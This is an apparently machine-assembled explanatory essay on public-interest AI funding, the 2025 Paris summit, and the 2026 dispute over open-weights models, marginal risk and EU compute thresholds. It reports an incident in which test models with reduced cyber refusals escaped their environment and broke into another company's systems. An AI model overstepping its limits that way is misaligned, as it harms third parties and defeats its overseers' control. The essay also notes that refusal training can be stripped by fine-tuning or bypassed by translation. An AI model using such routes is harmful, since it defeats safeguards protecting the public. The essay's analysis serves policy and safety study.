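# Public-interest AI commons and the open-weights safety debate

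## Public-interest AI at the Paris summit and the complaint that safety was pushed aside

Public-interest AI is AI that people fund and build for public benefit rather than the funder's profit. Governments, charitable foundations and some technology companies pay for projects such as recordings of languages that commercial developers neglect, small models for a single job, and software for auditing other people's AI systems. Most supporters want the results to be open, which brings them close to a separate dispute over whether developers should let anyone download powerful AI models. Many AI safety researchers consider this dangerous. Both subjects came up at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France and its partners used the summit to launch Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI, and people worried about advanced AI complained afterwards that governments had stopped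 taking severe risks seriously.

### Open weights, public goods and commons

A trained AI model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus some code to run them. A developer releases open weights by publishing this file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The training data and training code usually stay private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for openness, so it had no reason to exaggerate this lack of disclosure. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Some open-weights models are also frontier models, since Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that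 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be excluded. Published weights fit that description fairly well. An AI commons is a looser arrangement in which a community shares datasets, models and tools under agreed rules, which may limit access. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence written to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. The steward of such a collection can refuse applicants or tighten the terms later. Anyone can download published weights without applying for access. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it cannot stop a downloaded copy from running, and the developer cannot recall that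 copy.

People who promote public-interest AI often say "public goods" when they mean a commons. A hospital dataset that only approved researchers may consult on a secure server is not a public good in the economist's sense, because other people can be kept out. The weights of a powerful model are very nearly a public good once anyone can download them, and safety researchers are alarmed because nobody can then be prevented from using them.

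### What governments agreed in Paris

The Paris summit was the third in a series that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. The first two focused on the dangers of frontier models, and companies made voluntary safety commitments at both. France wanted a broader meeting. *AI Action Summit*, a French Foreign Ministry page that set out the plan beforehand, included safety in its objective of wide access to "independent, safe and reliable AI". The other objectives were a smaller environmental footprint and effective, inclusive global governance.

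The AI Action Summit's main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The first action it records is the launch of a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator by a group of "founding members". The platform is meant to support "digital public goods" and reduce fragmentation between existing public and private efforts, through projects in data, model development, openness and transparency, audit, computing power, talent and financing. The other actions are an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to track how AI affects jobs.

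The signatories also said their approach rested partly on "solutions", with a focus on open AI models "in compliance with countries frameworks". They did not distinguish between a small open model for diagnosing crop disease and an open frontier model. Anyone worried about open frontier models would find no reassurance in the text beyond whatever the national frameworks require.

One of the statement's six paragraphs covers safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity, which roughly means disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. They make no new commitment on frontier models and do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. The words "safe, secure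 and trustworthy" appear twice elsewhere, in lists that impose no obligation.

Reports differ on the number of signatories. The copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) text published by the Canadian prime minister's office lists 58 countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. It does not list the United States or the United Kingdom.

### Current AI

Current AI, which its backers launched on the summit's second day, took up the public-interest work. Its launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists $400 million in funding from the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. It also lists nine countries as partners, including Germany, Chile, Kenya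 and Nigeria. France contributed €100 million. Kahn's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reports a target of $2.5 billion over five years.

Current AI divides its work into data, openness and accountability. The data work aims to widen access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as healthcare, education and media. The openness work covers open standards and tools, and the accountability work covers transparency, auditing and public engagement. Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI and was France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit, told Kahn that the bottleneck was data, not computing power. Much of the data needed for medical research or for analysing government policy is not on the internet, but governments hold it or could create it. Tisné added that anyone releasing such data would have to do so in "a secure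 and privacy-preserving way", which implies some limits on access to the commons.

Tisné spoke of small models for specific uses. One advantage was that developers could deploy them more safely, meaning without amplifying bias or discriminating against people. This is a valid sense of "safely", but safety meant something different at the Bletchley summit, and some of the quarrel over Paris comes from the two groups using the same word in different senses.

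Current AI has been slow to raise and spend money. The Next Web's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (July 2026) put total commitments at a little over $400 million, so the fund had hardly grown in seventeen months. It made its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million, less than one per cent of the money committed, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The grantees are building datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the territory it comes from, and tools for auditing AI systems. Asked about the small sum, Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, said that scale was a Big Tech way of measuring things.

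Current AI also worked with the Indian government's language unit to make Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection, and published the design for others to build on. In July 2026, in Geneva, it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, put together in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as a model, safety tooling or computing power. It has an agreement with the Japanese company Sakana AI for an open set of tools for Japanese and for communities in the Global South. The Next Web called it an open question whether a nonprofit can out-build companies that give models away to win market share. Judging by this record, Current AI has so far funded language data and assembled components made by others.

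### The critics, and what they were criticising

The best-known complaint came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a statement that Anthropic published after the summit, Amodei thanked the French government for convening the event but called it a "missed opportunity". He urged haste because he expected AI systems to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. For the same reason, he named three subjects that governments should put at the top of the next summit's agenda.

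Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI, so that authoritarian states could not use it to establish military dominance, and he wanted more attention to the supply chain for chips and chipmaking equipment. He also warned that people could use AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that AI systems could act on their own against their developers' intentions. More than 16 companies had promised to follow safety plans, and Amodei wanted governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and to help measure the dangers, with outside evaluators taking part. He said AI might bring the largest change to the labour market in human history, and that governments ought to monitor its economic effects and eventually make sure that everyone shares in the gains.

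Press coverage mostly quoted Amodei's phrases "missed opportunity" and "country of geniuses in a datacenter." The full statement doesn't mention open weights, open-source AI, Current AI, or public-interest AI under any name. Its argument could be extended to open weights, since a hostile state or a terrorist group can download a file as easily as a student can, but Amodei didn't extend it there. The position he took on open weights in July 2026 is separate. The statement's proposals also don't obviously compete with Current AI's. Making companies disclose how they follow their safety plans requires legislation and would take very little money from a budget for language datasets.

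Later that month, on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, Amodei again complained about the agenda, this time more bluntly. He compared the summit to a trade show and regretted that the spirit of Bletchley had gone.

Others also complained that safety had been pushed aside. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety prepared for the summit, wrote that leaders had missed the chance to take the risks more seriously, though he granted that the discussions of health and the environment mattered. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which the institute considered vague and unambitious. The analysis also describes side events in Paris that week, separate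 from the government negotiations, on frontier risks, particularly loss of human control.

Some observers approved of the change. *The Paris AI Summit*, written by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called the declaration a "welcome shift" away from a rhetoric of AI safety that had centred on existential threats, especially at Bletchley. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, who direct AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated decisions, were pleased that AI's environmental impact had become what they saw as a lasting issue in international politics. Approval in both pieces was qualified. Both titles include "missed opportunity", the phrase Amodei also used, though AlgorithmWatch added a question mark. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science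 and Resources, presented the Statement as a continuation of earlier work, saying that it "builds on" the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. That description is hard to reconcile with the text, which only commends the earlier summits and notes what companies promised there.

### Did the commons push safety out?

Critics of the Paris summit made the displacement objection, or something close to it: that public-interest AI took attention or money away from work on severe risks. The evidence for this is mixed. The proliferation objection is that openly released models give dangerous capabilities to anyone who wants them, and a person can hold either objection without the other. A government that moved its safety budget into an archive of endangered languages would displace safety work without spreading dangerous capabilities. Only the proliferation objection would apply to a company that published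 the weights of a dangerous model at its own expense, because the release would take nothing from anyone's safety budget.

The objection looks weak as a claim about money. Nothing in the launch documents suggests that any funder took its contribution out of a safety programme. The sums, $3.2 million in grants to four organisations sixteen months after the launch, are also too small to have left such a programme seriously short of money. Current AI's remit includes auditing AI systems, which is safety work in the broad sense. So is the work of ROOST, a nonprofit that launched at the same summit to build free safety tools for online platforms.

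Whether public-interest AI drew attention away from safety is harder to judge, because a summit has limited time and a declaration has limited space. The critics have a case here, since France chose the themes, put public-interest AI first among the actions and gave frontier safety one paragraph of praise. Kahn read Current AI as part of a French effort to frame AI policy around opportunities as well as risks. Tasioulas and colleagues praised the move away from existential threats, which the critics deplored.

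But the commons was probably not the reason safety was pushed aside. President Macron arrived at the summit with €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, most of it private, which is more than 250 times Current AI's $400 million. According to CSIS, leaders preferred to talk about action, faster progress and innovation, and civil society groups objected that the summit was advancing the AI race. A fund for neglected languages was a minor part of this. There is little reason to think the Statement's safety paragraph would have been any longer without the Public Interest AI Platform.

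The United States and Britain did not sign the Statement, and neither was a country partner in Current AI, so enthusiasm for public datasets cannot explain their positions. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against heavy regulation. Britain declined to sign partly because it thought the text covered national security too thinly, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Competition with China, the hope of investment and dislike of regulation explain most of this. Public-interest AI made the new agenda look generous, and critics may fairly resent that, but cancelling it would not have brought the old agenda back.

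The signatories also made little provision for returning to safety. The AI Action Summit text listed the coming events as a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on ethics, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit, none of which was a meeting about frontier safety. India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of its seven themes. Safety was back on the programme, but it was not the reason for meeting, and it was well short of the top of the agenda, where Amodei had wanted it. Another theme was the democratisation of AI resources, which is close to what Current AI does, so the Delhi organisers, at least, saw no need to choose between that and safety.

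## Why open weights worry safety researchers, and the dispute of July 2026

The proliferation objection applies to any sufficiently dangerous model, whether a company, a charity or a government paid for it, because it concerns what people can do with the weights after publication. Supporters of open weights accept most of this reasoning but disagree with critics about how much harm a given release adds and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Both questions became urgent in Washington in July 2026, after a Chinese company announced an open model close to the frontier.

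### What happens after a release

If a developer trains a model that finds software flaws well enough to help a criminal, it can keep some control over misuse by keeping the weights private. Every user then has to send requests to the developer's servers, so it can scan those requests for signs of abuse, close accounts, and repair safeguards that people get around. Publishing the weights removes these controls, because people can copy the file, run it on their own computers and pass it on. The developer may never learn that anyone is misusing the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of these controls as permanent.

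After a model's weights are published, only the safeguards inside the model remain, chiefly refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training, often easily, according to UK AISI. One person with the skill to do this can then share the altered copy with many who lack it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary customisation on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes some of the strongest open-weights models, co-wrote that framework, so these concerns don't come only from closed developers criticising their rivals.

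Developers cannot recall published weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, warned that there is no way to make sure that every copy receives safety updates. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo a release, even a dangerous one. Because the developer cannot shut anyone out, published weights are a public good that a student in Nairobi with no credit card can use, but an extortion gang can use them too. Such misuse can cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing it as a shared international interest.

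Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced groups. This barrier is short-lived. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

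Tse and colleagues also leave loss of human control off their list because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The proliferation objection therefore applies mostly to misuse by people. It applies much less strongly to AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, the other danger Amodei raised after Paris.

### Marginal risk

A model that can help a criminal may still make little difference if the criminal could have found the same help elsewhere. Researchers therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus on judging openness this way. Under its definition, marginal risk can be negative, since a release can also reduce a risk.

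How much a new model helps a criminal depends heavily on what it is compared with. Nearly any recent model adds something to a search engine and a shelf of textbooks, but nearly any new one adds very little to last month's best open model. If regulators use only the second comparison, a long series of releases could each pass while together taking a criminal from no help to expert help.

A fair comparison between an open model and a closed model of equal ability must account for the closed model's safeguards. If the closed model refuses most dangerous requests and its developer bans persistent offenders, an open model without working refusals adds risk, though less if criminals can easily buy stolen access to the closed one. The risk also depends on timing. A model that finds software flaws may be dangerous in March but tolerable in October, after software companies have repaired the flaws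 it could find.

According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk of releasing a model's weights. That leaves developers and governments to decide for each model whether they do.

### Kimi K3 and the talk in Washington

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it was clearly the strongest open model yet. He thought open models now lagged closed ones by perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine.

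Some American officials again wanted to restrict Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered in 2025 putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off unlicensed American access to them. The White House had considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who disliked regulation killed these plans, but some of those opponents had since left.

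Within days the administration took a narrower position. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended open models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Moonshot denied the accusation, and the law and policy site Just Security judged it technically weak.

UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested how dangerous Kimi K3 is, which is a separate question from theft. According to The Decoder, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had directed it to do so and given it network access. K3 also completed a simulated network attack, though TechInformed notes that the network had no defenders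 and that setting off alarms carried no penalty.

K3 did worse on harder tasks. On 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. K3 scored 32 per cent on the benchmark as a whole, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, an open model Z.AI released in June.

So K3's marginal risk in cyberattacks, compared with a model anyone could already download, was probably real but modest. The assessment did not cover biology. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote the most widely discussed attack on open weights that week. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that even he said he "might be fine" with open models at this level of marginal risk.

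### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July, an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 235 by early August. The longer list in Microsoft's copy of the letter includes Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed, and Sakana AI, one of Current AI's partners.

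Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper access, more competition, and customers' control over their own data. On safety, the signatories first argued that many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Finally, they warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because intruders can breach those models and outsiders cannot see when they go wrong.

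An incident that same month supports the last argument, since keeping the weights closed did not prevent it. OpenAI was testing models with some of their cyber refusals reduced when the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem.

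The evidence on scrutiny is more mixed. UK AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems and finds little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weights models. Researchers can study open models more freely, but they have not yet produced many safeguards that last after release.

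The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They wrote that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They rejected prohibition and instead asked policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. This last request is close to what Current AI does, and a government could grant it in full without anyone publishing the weights of a frontier model.

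Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

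Amodei's greater fear, as in February 2025, was that authoritarian governments would take the lead in AI, a risk that hardly depends on whether anyone publishes the weights. He wanted tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. He also proposed guarding against misuse by requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt, but publicly funded models above the threshold would still need testing. He thought testing should also be used to determine whether open models pose more risk than closed ones.

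Both documents oppose a ban. They accept that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and that developers lose control of weights after release. Both favor targeted measures against improper distillation. However, Amodei disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

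They also differ over timing. The signatories favoured evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and did not ask for compulsory tests. If regulators wait for an open model to cause demonstrated harm, copies will already be in circulation when they act. Amodei's proposal avoids that problem, but despite the phrase "no ban", it could still result in bans on individual open models. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Anthropic had proposed in June that the government be able to block frontier releases that fail independent safety tests.

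American regulators also have no direct control over what Moonshot publishes. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include China, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Z.AI gave a small voluntary example in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners. The White House did not go as far as Amodei wanted. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House framework provides for cooperation before release and includes an explicit assurance that nothing in it restricts open models afterwards.

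### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The signatories wrote that open models "broaden defensive capability". Amodei took them to mean that defenders gain more than attackers, which is a stronger claim and the one that matters for safety. Whether it is true depends on what defenders have to do.

Software is the favourable case because a company that finds a flaw can send a fix to every user over the internet at almost no cost. After Mozilla gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from powerful AI, but Mythos is a closed model, so if anything the episode favours giving defenders a head start over publishing the weights. Hugging Face is a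 better example for the letter. Mishcon de Reya notes that during the July break-in, the commercial models available to Hugging Face's defenders restricted the cyber capabilities they needed. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

Attackers can also study a fix to find the flaw it corrects and work out how to attack computers whose owners have not yet installed it. Until recently this took scarce expertise. Anthropic reported that Mythos built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open GLM-5.3 had done the same with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, across six releases and for roughly $1,000 each. Z.AI had tested that model for two weeks before releasing it. Testing can keep such an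 ability from being released only if someone also decides which results should stop a release.

Vaccines are much harder to deliver than software patches. Scientists have to design and test them, factories have to make millions of doses, and nurses have to inject people one at a time. Amodei worried that capable models might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. Giving every health ministry the same model might speed up the design work but would help factories and clinics much less. Amodei's worry was about future models, and he gave no measurements. Still, one such field would show that broad access does not always favour defenders.

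The balance between attackers and defenders can shift quickly even in software, as events in Britain in autumn 2026 show. In September, Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he quoted a maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. For example, a defender may need permission to take a hospital's computers offline, while an attacker needs an exploit that works. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were then issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

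By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The marginal risk therefore lay in cheaper, faster and more persistent attacks, which still threaten organisations that neglect basic security. Open weights are only part of the cause, because the resellers sell illicit access to models on other companies' servers.

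Defenders' best protection is probably the lag between closed and open models, which gives them time to prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. UK AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened since July. Lambert, in Interconnects, called the lag a natural buffer but thought even nine months was very short.

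The claim that defenders gain more is plausible for software companies that can update their users quickly, but doubtful for organisations that install fixes slowly, and it may well be wrong for biology. For example, Mozilla can repair a great deal in six months, while a hospital with old equipment cannot. The Next Web quotes Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI making a similar comparison with a ransomware crew, which can change tactics in a week.

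### State provision and self-interest

Ball's main objection to open weights was economic. In his post on K3, which Dellinger quotes at length, he called them "inherently decelerationist". He argued that if customers can run a nearly equal model for the price of the computing power, closed developers earn less and investors put less money into the next generation. He predicted that this would end in "full AI communism", a "dystopian hellscape" in which the state provides AI as a "public good" and "digital public infrastructure". Governments in Paris had used almost the same terms with approval.

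Slower investment is not obviously bad for safety. Lambert agreed with Ball that open models would slow the frontier labs, but welcomed this because it would give society more time to deal with new capabilities and leave less power with a few companies. Ball's claim that cheap models lead to state provision of AI is harder to accept. Moonshot is a company trying to win customers, and Current AI is a long way from supplying a country with AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues that Ball misunderstands how markets create value.

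David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, responded that the leading closed labs, already a duopoly by revenue, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". When Anthropic did not sign the letter, Sacks and others said it was using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. His exemption for less capable models partly addresses the charge. Mishcon de Reya considered a capability threshold the right structure, but noted that a rich lab can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. It also did not think AI labs should set the threshold alone.

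Sacks's account does not fit OpenAI and Google well, since both sell closed models and signed the letter. The other side has interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Dellinger notes reports that Sacks has nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI. The motives are worth knowing, but the British and American tests of K3 are better evidence of whether its weights were safe to publish.

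## When a publicly funded model or dataset would carry the risk

Public money has mostly bought things far less capable than Kimi K3. It has paid for voice recordings, small models, software that helps a hospital run another developer's model and, in Switzerland, a fairly large language model trained from scratch. The risk from each depends on whether it gives people a dangerous ability they could not get before or only makes an existing one easier to reach.

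### Language data, small models and packaged software

Datasets of neglected languages are the easiest case. A collection of recorded speech helps a model understand the people who speak that language, and teaches it nothing about viruses or software flaws. It does make the model more fluent, which propagandists can use. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a Swiss model trained on more than 1,800 languages, describes a test for this. Common detectors of machine-written text caught the model's disinformation, and in the smallest languages the model made enough mistakes for readers to notice without a detector. Readers will find such text harder to spot as models improve and make fewer mistakes.

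The same team found that Apertus resisted false medical beliefs less reliably in smaller languages. Most safety work is in English, and translating a harmful request is a known way around a model's refusals. A local-language model can therefore be less safe than an English one even if it contains no new dangerous knowledge. Small models built for a single job, unless that job is biology, also add little to what an attacker can already do, because anyone who wants help with an attack can download a stronger model.

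Projects that package existing open models let more people use those models' abilities but don't add new ones. In September 2026 Mozilla and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, announced a free "foundation layer" for organisations that want to run AI on their own machines. It includes a working version that users can install and a published standard that lets them swap any part for a better one. The Canadian government supports the project, and the hardware company Hypertec is adding $1 million in the first year. The announcement is unclear about whether Mozilla or the government provided the initial $5 million.

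Mozilla and Mila want to remove the technical difficulty that keeps small organisations from using open models, but that difficulty also holds back some criminals. A fraudster who cannot set up a large model today might manage it with a good installer. The effect is probably small, since one skilled person can already share a working copy with many others. But because the parts of their package are interchangeable, it would run a dangerous model as readily as a harmless one, so any effective check has to come before someone publishes the model.

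AI Potluck is a similar case. Its page *AI built and owned by the public* describes a product made entirely of open-source components. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, an article from EPFL, one of the universities that built Apertus, says AI Potluck is a twelve-month project of Current AI. Its money therefore comes from Current AI's backers, which are the French government, foundations and companies. Its first product, the chatbot Alpha Chat, runs on Apertus, which anyone could already download. Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of provenance, openness, governance and languages. EPFL's article does not list dangerous capabilities among the criteria. If the evaluation did leave them out, that probably did no harm with this model but could with a stronger one.

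### Apertus and the European compute threshold

Apertus is a useful test case because its developers published nearly everything about it. Researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026).

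The EU's AI Act sorts large models partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training them. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forwards takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more. For the larger Apertus model this gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the figure at 6.74 × 10^24. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the information page for the July 2026 update, reports further training for both sizes.

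| Model | Training tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 | 9% |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

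Apertus is not far below the threshold of 10^25 training operations. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion. A model twice the size would pass it with the same 15 trillion tokens. The Swiss team lists training larger models among its next steps.

Below the threshold, the Act exempts open-source developers from some duties. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and foreign developers do not have to appoint an EU representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and they cannot charge for it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, these exemptions do not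 apply, and its developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

Public ownership does not exempt a model's provider from the AI Act, whose current definition of a provider includes public authorities and covers models supplied free of charge (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under separate rules for finished applications, the Act exempts open-source ones unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules, which cover chatbots.

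The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, says the targeted amendments streamline some requirements and allow more time for others. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to its FAQ. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Apertus was released a month too late to qualify.

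### What the threshold misses

Compute is a convenient trigger because regulators can count it before anyone has tested a model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. One reason is that a developer who trains on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, gets more ability from each operation. Amodei, in his July statement for Anthropic, argued that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chip supply would ordinarily permit. The Swiss team uses the same technique harmlessly to make compact versions of Apertus.

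Later training is another gap because, in the European Commission's reading, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the larger Apertus, that means about 5 trillion tokens of further training. The update to version 1.5 took 2 trillion, so an outside company could have done it without becoming a provider. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute. Training Apertus on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology would use one fifty-thousandth of the original compute.

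Specialised biology models can fall below the threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released with open weights in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code. Its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations by the formula, a fifth of the threshold. It may not count as a general-purpose model either, because the Commission's working test requires both 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. Yet a tool for designing genomes is arguably more relevant to biological weapons than a chatbot trained with five times the compute.

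The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. For open weights the designation would have to come before release, when outsiders usually know least about a model.

### Capability tests, and who would pay for them

A capability test measures what a model can do, however much compute was used to train it. A fair test of an open model has to begin by removing its refusals, because an attacker would. Testers can then see how far the model gets with, say, a laboratory procedure or a software exploit, and estimate the marginal risk by comparing the result with what search engines and existing open models already offer.

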